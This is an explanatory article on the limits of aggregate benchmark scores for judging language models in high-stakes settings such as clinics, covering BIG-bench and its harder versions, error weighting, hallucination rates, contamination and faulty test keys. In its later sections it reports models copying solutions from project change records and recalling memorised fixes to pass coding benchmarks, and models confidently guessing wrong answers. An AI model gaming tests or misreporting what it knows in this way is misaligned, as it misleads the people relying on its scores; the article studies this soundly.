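# Limits of Aggregate Benchmarks for Judging AI Systems in High-Stakes Use

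## What BIG-bench and similar benchmarks measure

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a standard test in which every model gets the same questions and the same procedure marks the answers. Most well-known benchmarks today test large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a passage or answer a request. Benchmarks make models easy to compare. They also tend to produce a single score, which people quote in product announcements, news reports and policy papers, usually without the questions behind it. This becomes a problem when someone uses the score to decide whether a hospital, a court or a transport operator can depend on a model.

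BIG-bench (Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark) is a large collection of tests from 2022. Two harder versions followed. All three are static benchmarks, meaning each has a fixed set of inputs and a fixed way of scoring the model's outputs.

### From one item to one number

The smallest unit of a benchmark is the item, a single question or test case. A task is a group of items that test the same skill. One task in the BIG-bench family deals with Boolean expressions, which combine "true" and "false" with words such as "not" and "and". *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the item "not ( ( not not True ) ) is" from this task, in which the model has to supply the missing word. The two inner negations cancel out and the outer one turns True into False, so the answer key is "False". Schaeffer and colleagues scored by exact match, which gives 1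 point if the model's answer is the same string of characters as the key and 0 otherwise.

The rest is averaging. If $s_i$ is the score on item $i$, a task with $n$ items gets the score

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

and a benchmark with $K$ tasks gets

$$A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} T_k.$$

An aggregate score is one number that combines results over many questions or tasks, usually by averaging. If a model gets 230 of 250 Boolean items right, its score on that task is 92%. One more mistake would lower the task score by 0.4 percentage points and the average over 23 tasks by less than 0.02 percentage points.

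Scoring a benchmark also involves choosing how to read the model's answer. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes the method of the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that took submissions until March 2025. Its software turned every question into multiple choice and took the letter the model rated most probable. A model therefore always gave an answer, and had no way to say that it did not know or to ask for a missing fact, which a doctor with a doubtful case would often do. *SUPERNOVA* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, instead used a prompt that told the model to think step by step and then write its answer after a set phrase.

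Exact match also ignores how the model got to its answer. Schaeffer and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model, by putting three worked examples in front of each question. One version of the examples had valid reasoning, while another had nonsense added to the reasoning (one step claimed that English does not permit multiple negatives) but kept the correct final answers. Averaged over 23 hard BIG-bench tasks, Codex did nearly as well with the nonsensical examples as with the valid ones, and better with either than with none. The study covered one model, which is now old, but the result means that a higher score on a "reasoning" test need not come from better reasoning. Researchers call this issue construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing its makers say it measures.

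### BIG-bench and the wish to see ahead

BIG-bench grew out of dissatisfaction with earlier tests. Models soon passed the human comparison score on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks with a public ranking. Its replacement, SuperGLUE, had eight harder tasks and a single-number score, and models beat people on it in less than 18 months. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (Akkus, Djakovic et al., 2023), a textbook by students in Munich, describes three objections that BIG-bench's founders had to existing benchmarks. The benchmarks were useful only for a short time. They tested narrow skills, often ones that models already had, so they could not reveal unexpected ones. Many also relied on answer labels from people who were not experts and had not written the task.

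The founders' remedy was to let anyone submit a task. Reviewers judged each submission on ten criteria, one of which required the author to explain why the skill was worth measuring. According to Deeplearning.ai's article *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a task also had to make sense to people, defeat the models of the day and be "not solvable by memorizing the internet." Kearns, citing the 2022 paper by Srivastava and colleagues, reports that about 450 authors at 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks. In some of the odder ones, the model has to find the single winning move in a chess game, guess a film from a row of emojis or play a part in a mock trial. Others cover biology, physics, software and social bias. The organisers tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and several Google models of different sizes, and gave the same tasks to a team of people who could search the internet.

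According to SourcePulse's *BIG-bench by google*, an unofficial summary of the project's files, the project also had a public leaderboard and a smaller selection of tasks, BIG-bench Lite, for cheaper testing. The task files contain a marker string so that developers can recognise them and keep them out of training data. This is meant to prevent contamination, which occurs when a model learns from text that includes test items or their answers.

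BIG-bench's stated purpose was to probe language models and "extrapolate" their future capabilities. Extrapolation worked rather well within the benchmark. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, collected 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families. They trained a small neural network to predict a model's score on a task from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. When they held back a random selection of results for testing, the network explained more than 95% of the variation in scores. When they held back every result for certain combinations of model family and task, which is closer to the situation of someone with a new model, the share fell to 86%. They predicted BIG-bench scores from other BIG-bench scores and did not try to predict how well a model would do a job.

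### The harder versions

Running 204 tasks is expensive, and models had already mastered some of them. In 2022 Suzgun and colleagues cut the collection down to BIG-Bench Hard. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Suzgun's team removed tasks that had more than three subtasks, had fewer than 103 examples, lacked scores from human raters, or needed a scoring method other than multiple choice or exact match. They then dropped every task on which the best model beat the average human rater, which left 23 tasks. From each subtask, they drew up to 250 questions at random, for a total of 6,511.

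BIG-Bench Hard consists of tasks on which the models of 2022 did worse than ordinary human raters and whose answers a computer can mark. Nobody chose the tasks for their importance to any particular use. A score on BIG-Bench Hard is also not a good substitute for a score on the whole of BIG-bench. Ye and colleagues found a set of tasks one third the size of BIG-Bench Hard that predicted the remaining results just as well.

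Models that had trailed the raters on these tasks when asked for only an answer did much better once researchers prompted them to write out intermediate steps. Kazemi and colleagues (2025) reported in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that the leading newer models scored above 90%. The benchmark is now saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for it to separate them.

Kazemi and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, found other faults in BIG-Bench Hard besides its age. A model could get a high score partly by chance. On a question with $m$ options, blind guessing earns $1/m$ on average, and of the 19 tasks for which Kearns gives the number of options, eight offer only two. A program that guessed at random on all 19 would average about 30%. Guessing helps better models too. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the items and guesses at the rest, its expected score is

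$$k + \frac{1-k}{m},$$

so a score of 90% on a two-option task is what a model would get by knowing 80% of the answers and tossing a coin for the others.

Kazemi and colleagues also found shortcuts, ways to reach the right answer without the skill that the task is supposed to test. Kearns reproduces an item from the geometric shapes task that shows how easily a shortcut can arise. The item gives the drawing commands for a figure and asks for the figure's name. The command for each straight side starts with the letter L. There are eight Ls, and the answer is "octagon", so a program can get the item right by counting the Ls, without working out the figure's shape.

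BIG-Bench Hard has also been criticized for its short inputs, which average about 700 characters, or one fairly long paragraph. A contract or a patient's notes can run to many pages, and the relevant line may be anywhere in them.

BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaces each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with a harder one that calls for similar reasoning. Its tasks cover areas including sarcasm, humour, the order of events and puzzles with many constraints. The best model at its release scored 54.2% on a plain average and 44.8% on the harmonic mean, a type of average that a few low task scores pull down sharply.

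Models have since closed much of the gap to a perfect score on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card, from about April 2026, gives that model 74.4%, apparently also a plain average. The same card gives 19.3% for the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model, which ran without the newer model's built-in reasoning mode. LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* page, which collects published results, ranks Gemma 4 31B first, but it lists only nine models, and others could probably do better. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, placed Gemma 4 31B three points behind Qwen3.5 27B, a rival of about the same size, on a broader index. *SUPERNOVA*, also from April 2026, still gave 50% as the level of strong reasoning models, so such figures can be out of date when they are published.

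Models often saturate benchmarks quickly, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes tests that lasted months when their makers had expected years. Developers and testing firms have mostly responded with new tests and new aggregate scores. The index that Artificial Analysis now publishes combines nine benchmarks, including tests of office work and programming. The firm's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists no BIG-bench test among those nine or among the benchmarks it has retired.

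### Which model, what ability, and whether to rely on it

All these benchmarks test a model, but a hospital or law firm uses a deployed system, which is the model together with its instructions, tools, interface, users and workplace. The same model can be part of one deployed system in which a pharmacist checks every output and another in which the output goes straight to the patient. A high-stakes setting is one where an error can cause death, injury, loss of liberty or large financial loss.

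Suppose a clinic wants a language model to sort patients' messages by urgency. Its managers might ask which of two models is better, or what a model can do, such as recognise a heart attack from a patient's vague description. At some point they also have to ask whether the finished system is safe to rely on in their clinic, with their patients and nurses. People often confuse these questions, but a benchmark score is much better evidence for some of them than for others.

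An aggregate benchmark score is most useful for choosing between two models. Both have faced the same items under the same rules, so a large gap in scores probably reflects a real difference, at least on that mix of tasks. The mix may not resemble the intended use, such as sorting messages, and once both models score above 90%, the gap may be too small to mean much.

A correct answer to a hard item shows that a model can solve it, provided the model could not have guessed or memorised the answer. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that it can't, because the same model may succeed with a different prompt. This happened on BIG-Bench Hard when researchers asked for intermediate steps.

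Whether the system is safe to rely on depends on how often it fails on the messages this clinic receives, how bad the failures are, whether a nurse catches them, and what happened to urgent messages before the clinic had the system. No item in BIG-bench records any of this. An ordinary score can fail to show even how consistent a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but the same five averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right every time, over repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Kelly and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks measure the upper limit of a model's ability and hide its worst performance, which matters more in a clinic.

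Researchers built BIG-bench to find out what language models can do and to forecast what later models will be able to do. Its leaderboard also served to compare models. They did not build it to certify deployed systems. A model that scores 90% on BIG-Bench Hard could have an error rate far below or far above 10% in a clinic, because the score comes from questions on topics such as penguins, adjective order and shuffled balls, while patients will be writing about symptoms such as chest pain.

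## What an average score hides

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, published in *Science*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) object that researchers report mostly aggregate scores. These scores make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation, a concern the paper raises with uses such as medical diagnosis and autonomous driving in mind. They also object that researchers rarely release the item-by-item results that would let others find out.

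### Where the errors fall

A program that classified photographs of faces as male or female was right 90% of the time. In a 2018 study, Buolamwini and Gebru broke down its errors and found that it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

The 90% also depended on whose photographs were in the test. The same program would have scored 99.2% on photographs of lighter-skinned men only, 65.5% on photographs of darker-skinned women only, and about 82% on an even mix of the two.

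To put this generally, suppose that a benchmark's items fall into groups, such as types of patient. Write $q_g$ for the share of items in group $g$ and $e_g$ for the system's error rate on that group. The average score is

$$\text{Score} = 1 - \sum_g q_g\, e_g.$$

Whoever built the benchmark set the shares $q_g$, but a clinic has its own mix of patients. The clinic should expect a different average unless the two mixes are similar or the system does about equally well on every group.

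Burnell and colleagues cite BIG-bench as an example of a benchmark whose average score is hard to interpret. Its leaderboard gives equal weight to more than 200 very different tasks, so a sports task affects the total as much as a causal reasoning task. Equal weighting is a decision about what matters, and they complain that researchers seldom think such decisions through or explain them.

An AI system with a good average score can still fail in strange ways. In one study of breast cancer screening, an AI system did better overall than six radiologists, yet it missed several cancers that all six had found. The researchers couldn't easily explain why. A hospital that replaced its radiologists because of the overall result would start to miss cancers that any of the six would have caught. Radiologists and the system together might well catch more cancers than either would alone.

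### What an error costs

A clinic also has to consider how much harm each error does. Expected loss combines this with the error rates. For each type of case, one multiplies how often it comes up by the system's error rate and by the cost of an error, then adds up the results:

$$\text{Loss} = \sum_g n_g\, e_g\, c_g.$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of cases of type $g$ in some period and $c_g$ is the harm from one error on such a case. In an invented example, a clinic receives 900 routine messages and 100 emergencies and must choose between two systems for sorting them. An error on a routine message does 1 unit of harm, and a missed emergency does 50.

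| | Score on 900 routine cases | Score on 100 emergencies | Average over all cases | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 70% | 92.5% | 1,545 |
| System B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 590 |

Suppose a missed emergency counts as 50 times worse than a routine error. System A makes 45 routine errors and misses 30 emergencies, so its loss is 45 + 30 × 50 = 1,545. System B makes 90 routine errors but misses only 10 emergencies, so its loss is 90 + 10 × 50 = 590. A would rank higher on a leaderboard that counts all errors equally, with 75 errors to B's 100, even though its loss is more than two and a half times as large.

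Treating a missed emergency as 50 times as bad as a routine error is only an illustration. People could reasonably disagree about the figure, but in this example they wouldn't need to settle it. The two losses are equal when a missed emergency is 2.25 times as bad as a routine error, and B is the better choice at any higher ratio. The choice also depends on how common emergencies are. At a ratio of 50, A becomes the better choice if fewer than about one message in 200 is an emergency.

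An online essay, *The Benchmark Trap*, proposes that researchers routinely rescore the same results under a range of plausible assumptions about how serious an error is, and report whether the ranking of models changes. If the ranking stays the same across the whole range, a buyer can use it without deciding how serious an error is. Otherwise, the buyer knows to decide that first.

An unweighted accuracy score counts missing a heart attack and marking a repeat prescription urgent as equally bad, so it is not neutral. Benchmark makers who don't want to choose weights for a hospital can publish the error rate for each group and let the hospital decide how serious each error is and how often each group occurs there. The hospital would still have to check whether those error rates hold for its own patients.

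### Plain and harmonic means

Even without weighting errors by their harm, the choice of average can decide which system scores higher. Averaging the score on routine messages with the score on emergencies gives system A 82.5% and system B 90%.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* has a real example. The best general-purpose model in its tests in early 2025, meaning the best one without special training to reason at length, was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It got 23.9% of the questions right. Its harmonic mean over the 23 tasks was only 9.8%. The formula is

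$$H = \frac{K}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{T_k + 1}},$$

where $K$ is the number of tasks and $T_k$ is the percentage score on task $k$. The added 1 prevents a division by zero when a model gets nothing right on a task.

This formula uses the reciprocal of each score, so a score near zero produces a very large term. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.5% on finding meeting times in several calendars, 1.5% on keeping track of objects whose properties change, and 3.5% on reconstructing damaged tables. Those three tasks make up 55% of the sum in the denominator, more than the other 20 combined. Adding ten points to the calendar score would raise the harmonic mean from 9.8% to 13.0%, while adding ten points to the film recommendation score, which was 59.5%, would leave it at 9.8%. Either change would raise average accuracy by 0.4 points.

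The benchmark's makers prefer the harmonic mean because a plain average can make a model look good when it excels at a few tasks and fails at others. The two averages can also rank models differently. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, got about 35% of the questions right, more than any of the general-purpose models. But two of those models had a higher harmonic mean than R1's 6.8%, partly because R1 scored zero on two tasks.

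For high-stakes use, the harmonic mean has the advantage of dropping sharply when a model fails completely at something. But it doesn't measure harm, since the tasks that lower it most are the ones on which the model scores worst, and these may or may not matter to the person choosing a system. Several models also scored below random guessing on certain tasks. Kazemi and colleagues found that this was mostly because the models kept generating text until it degenerated, without giving a final answer.

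### Wrong answers and missing answers

A missing answer and a confident wrong answer both score zero, but they affect a clinic differently. A nurse can see that an answer is missing and deal with the message, but may not notice a wrong answer because it can look just like a right one.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, separates the two. Its questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities, and a model may decline to answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that it didn't get right, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer:

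$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The test also has a net score, which adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. It runs from −100 to 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. About a year later the best net score was 54, on a version from which the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

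In autumn 2026, leading models differed greatly in how much they guessed. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The difference is its 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply an accuracy of about 59% and about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

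Claude Fable 5.1 answered about nine more questions in every hundred correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon is better if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. In medicine or law it often would, unless someone checks every answer.

Accuracy can also hide a large change in how often models guess. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92%, meaning it nearly always guessed when it lacked the answer. For its successor, GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% and only a modest gain in accuracy. By November there was a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but a buyer can't tell from that rank how often it guesses.

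The hallucination rate can also mislead. It ignores correct answers, so a model that knows 98% of the answers and guesses wrong on the rest has a hallucination rate of 100%, despite being wrong on only 2% of questions. The rate also depends heavily on the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's own launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. OpenAI told the magazine that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Both figures are far below 51%, presumably because OpenAI used different questions and perhaps a different definition.

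Artificial Analysis folds accuracy and the hallucination rate into its overall Intelligence Index, so most people will see neither. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists the rest, including 15% each for a test of office work and a test of programming. With these weights, a fall in the hallucination rate from 92% to 51% adds about two points to the index, as much as a rise of about 20 points in accuracy. A software company might be happy with those weights, but a law firm worried about invented precedents probably wouldn't be. Since Artificial Analysis publishes its weights, the law firm could choose its own and recalculate the index.

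### Publishing results item by item

Recalculating in this way requires more than a total. Burnell and colleagues offer four guidelines for researchers and companies that report results:

1. Break performance down by the features of a problem that affect it or might affect it, and explain the choice of average.
2. Design benchmarks to test specific abilities, vary the important features systematically, and label every item with them.
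3. Publish every recorded result for every system on every item.
4. Publish information about each test item, including the correct answer and the labelled features.

Researchers can use the labels to sort the errors. On one benchmark of spatial reasoning, the designers systematically varied the concept behind each puzzle, so researchers could see that AI systems did much worse with "boundary" than with "top" or "bottom". Item-level analysis can also expose shortcuts. It showed that a program which excelled at recognising ships and horses in photographs had learned to use backgrounds and watermarks that named the source of the picture.

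How widely researchers follow such guidelines today is unclear. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found only 4% of papers at the leading AI venues fully reported their results, but this may not describe current practice. They give several reasons for the low figure. Conferences limit space, leaderboards reward a high total, and cleaning and maintaining the data is extra work that brings little credit. Some researchers also fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish a discovery before they do.

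Benchmarks vary considerably in how much detail they make public. HELM, a broad benchmark for language models, includes item-by-item results for a variety of models, which Burnell and colleagues cite as an example to follow. BIG-bench's public files give results for each task, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* reports every model's score on all 23 tasks and releases the questions. Commercial testers tend to share less. Artificial Analysis published 600 questions, a tenth of the total, when it launched AA-Omniscience. Two of the most heavily weighted tests in its index, one of office work and one of programming, use private tasks.

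Publishing test items makes contamination more likely, which is a good reason for some of this secrecy and one the four guidelines don't address. Artificial Analysis looked for signs of contamination in October 2026 by comparing 86 models on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience. The two sets of net scores were almost perfectly correlated and differed by 0.2 points on average, so the models don't seem to have memorised the public questions. Testers who are still worried could keep the questions private and publish the results for each labelled group. Outsiders couldn't check the items, but a hospital could still see how a model did on emergencies.

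Breaking down a score by type of case takes time and expertise, because somebody has to decide which features matter and label the items. Small groups also give noisy results. If a system's true accuracy on some type of case is 90% and the benchmark has 25 such cases, the measured score will typically be off by about six points. Someone who compares dozens of small groups will find a few alarming gaps by chance. Burnell and colleagues recommend using large, varied sets of items, choosing the features in advance, and correcting for the number of comparisons. Rare failures are even harder to measure, because it takes a great many cases to show that a failure is rare.

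### Scores that rise and fall together

A serious argument for averages is that models that are good at one task tend to be good at others. If a common ability lies behind all the scores, it may not matter much which tasks the average includes or how it weights them.

Kearns ranked 4,395 open models on each of 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and compared the rankings for every pair of tasks. The average correlation was 0.64, where 1 means that two tasks put the models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.93 between two tasks that involve recalling details from a list, one about penguins and one about coloured objects. The lowest was 0.11, between a task on sports and a logic puzzle about who is lying.

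Factor analysis is a statistical method for looking for a few hidden variables behind such correlations. Here it produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a similar factor in other benchmark results and called it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns argues that the factor is mainly a stand-in for model size, the number of adjustable values a model learns in training. Larger models scored higher on the factor, and adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks to 0.48.

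Kearns then built a statistical model in which size contributes to several separate abilities, and found three main ones. The first covers simple counting and reading formulas, the second reasoning steps and a feel for meaning, and the third keeping track of a situation over many steps. This model predicted scores on left-out tasks somewhat better than the leading alternative, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

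A buyer may not care whether size or general ability explains the correlations. Even the moderate correlation of 0.48 supports a modest version of the defence: a model with a much higher broad average than another will probably also beat it on the next reasoning task. The average is a less certain guide to choosing between two leading models with similar scores, because the correlation comes from thousands of models that differ greatly in size and quality.

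A model can score much higher than another on average and still be no better at a particular skill. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* includes results for two OpenAI models that are now old. The general-purpose GPT-4o had a harmonic mean of 6.0%, and the reasoning model o3-mini had 44.8%. Yet both scored 54.0% on causal understanding, and o3-mini did worse at recognising sarcasm, with 24.0% against GPT-4o's 38.5%. A clinic might need such a skill to make sense of an ironic or understated message from a patient.

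Ye and colleagues provide more practical support for the defence. The small set of tasks that matched BIG-Bench Hard came from their search for a "small-bench", a small subset for predicting how a new family of models would do on the rest of BIG-bench. They drew 5,000 random sets of tasks and kept the best, and eight tasks were enough. Even ordinary random sets of 16 did as well as BIG-Bench Hard, and sets of deliberately dissimilar tasks also did well. Much of BIG-bench therefore seems redundant, at least for predicting BIG-bench scores.

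The predictor often overestimated how well a model would do, and larger models were harder to predict than smaller ones. Based on BIG-Bench Hard, it also ranked a two-billion-parameter Google model above a version of GPT-3 that did better on the full benchmark. In the easiest setting, the typical error was less than five percentage points, which is good enough for a rough ranking. But a clinic would care a great deal whether a system misses 2% of emergencies or 7%.

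Kearns, too, predicted only other benchmark scores, and describes the scenarios in BIG-Bench Hard as contrived and of no use for assessing safety. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that BIG-bench tasks come from researchers and may not resemble what people ask language models to do. Relying on a system in a clinic calls for evidence of predictive validity, the degree to which a score forecasts later performance in actual use. To measure it, someone would have to collect benchmark scores and error records for many deployed systems and check how well the scores predict the errors.

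Even if the two rankings matched perfectly, the clinic would not know whether the best candidate misses one emergency in a thousand or one in ten.

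## What reviews of benchmarks have found

Most researchers who introduce a new benchmark don't compare its results with anything closer to actual use. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 31.2% made such a comparison. Other reviewers have collected published criticisms of benchmarks, graded well-known ones against checklists, or audited a single benchmark item by item. They found that design faults are very common, but it is much harder to tell from a review how far a particular score would mislead a particular clinic.

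### Four kinds of validity

Much of this work borrows its standards from psychology, where researchers have long had to measure things that can't be measured directly, such as depression. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same standards to MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. A typical question gives a short written description of a patient, followed by a choice of diagnoses. Alaa and colleagues found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models tested models on exam-based benchmarks, most often MedQA.

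**Construct validity** becomes an issue when a developer cites a high MedQA score as proof that a model reasons like a doctor. The score supports that claim only if differences in MedQA scores mainly reflect differences in clinical reasoning. One model might instead score higher because it saw more exam questions in training. For people, a licensing exam is a rough sign of readiness to practise, and examiners have refined it over decades by observing human performance. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that it works the same way for language models.

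**Content validity** is how fully a benchmark's items cover its subject. To check it, a hospital could find the most common conditions in its records and count how many appear in MedQA.

**Ecological validity** is the degree to which a test resembles the setting of use. A MedQA vignette gives the model the relevant facts in a few sentences and a list of possible answers, whereas a real patient may not mention the most important symptom until asked. Some researchers have therefore replaced the vignettes with simulated conversations, and an Oxford trial had members of the public consult the models.

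MedQA would have predictive validity if a model's score on it predicted how accurately the model diagnoses real patients. Alaa and colleagues propose pairing vignettes with the records of similar patients and comparing the model's accuracy on the two. Researchers have run similar checks on the licensing exam itself, such as testing whether doctors' scores correlate with their later professional success. When Alaa and colleagues tested popular medical benchmarks against real clinical data, they reported "significant gaps" in construct validity.

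A test can have one kind of validity without another. A depression questionnaire that focused on sleep and appetite might predict who becomes ill but measure depression poorly, because it gave too little weight to low mood. A hospital might accept such a test if the predictions held for its own patients.

### How common weak design is

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts reviewed those, kept 445 and answered the same questions about each.

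| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

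One complete real-world task was writing a database query to answer a request in plain English. By contrast, 28.5% of the benchmarks used only artificial tasks, such as reading an invented conversation and working out what each speaker believes. When papers defined the ability they were testing, Bean and colleagues classed 47.8% of the definitions as contentious, giving "harmlessness" as an example.

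In 12.3% of the papers, the researchers took all their items from data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it is therefore weak evidence of how well the model handles harder numbers.

The lack of statistics matters most when two models have similar scores. On a test with 500 items, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a lead of two points could easily be due to chance.

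The review's percentages are also somewhat uncertain. A second reviewer checked a random sample of 46 papers, and average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, this would mean two reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time. They probably agreed more often about whether a paper reported uncertainty than about whether a definition was contentious. The review also gives obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight. It leaves out tests that companies released without peer review and those in specialist journals, where many medical benchmarks appear.

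Still, the review is good evidence that weak design is common in academic benchmarks. It can't establish that a particular score misleads about a particular use, because a test from a paper with a vague definition and no error bars could predict a hospital's error rate better than a test from a more careful paper. Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judged it "generally valid" for measuring performance on such problems, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more cautious about treating a GSM8K score as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

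### Leaked answers, faulty keys and gaming

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. The researchers began with one well-known critique, followed its references and the later papers that cited it, and sorted the complaints into nine groups, from poor documentation to commercial pressure. Because they looked only for criticism, their review can't show how common each fault is, but it is a useful guide to what can go wrong. In one case, a program that seemed good at detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition, so it was recognising patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed.

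Contamination can make a model's results depend on when a test problem was published. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, if they had appeared before 5 September 2021, but it failed every easy problem that had appeared later. It had probably memorised the older problems and their solutions.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents contamination in much newer models. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model gets a description of each problem and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI used its model GPT-5 to probe three others over as many as 15 turns and find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of the original human fix for some problems.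 Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a problem's ID.

GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly call for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release history.

A benchmark problem's answer key can be faulty as well as leaked. OpenAI audited 138 coding problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required an unstated detail, such as a function name, and therefore rejected correct solutions.

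The auditors chose problems that were hard for a model, so the figure of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it means that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, were faulty. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty problems could account for most of the remaining 19 points. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro.

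OpenAI retracted that recommendation less than five months later, in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspect. AI agents then examined the suspect tasks under a researcher's supervision, and this process labelled 200 as broken. Human engineers, five to a task, labelled 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Some hidden tests rejected correct work, while others could accept an incomplete fix. Auditors have also found errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

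A third problem is that developers who target a benchmark score can raise it without improving the underlying ability much, and models can find shortcuts of their own. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

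Such effects are hard to measure, but the published figures allow a minimum estimate of how much of the top score is suspect. In eight months, the best result on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70% from sound tasks, so at least 10 points of the top score came from broken ones. Passing a broken task is weak evidence of skill, because the tests may have been too lenient, or the model may have guessed, remembered or looked up what they required.

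OpenAI's models compete on these tests, so the company has an interest in which ones people trust. But it helped create SWE-bench Verified and published examples from that benchmark that outsiders can check.

### Grading the benchmarks

*BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, graded 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria of good practice, such as involving experts in the subject, publishing working code and naming a contact person. A benchmark could get 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion, and an average of 10 counted as reasonably good. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, averaged 11.0. MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, came last with 5.5. Developers often report results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the makers neither ran the same model several times nor reported any measure of uncertainty. Reuel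 and colleagues did not assess construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and they warn that a good grade is not enough to show that a benchmark suits a particular use.

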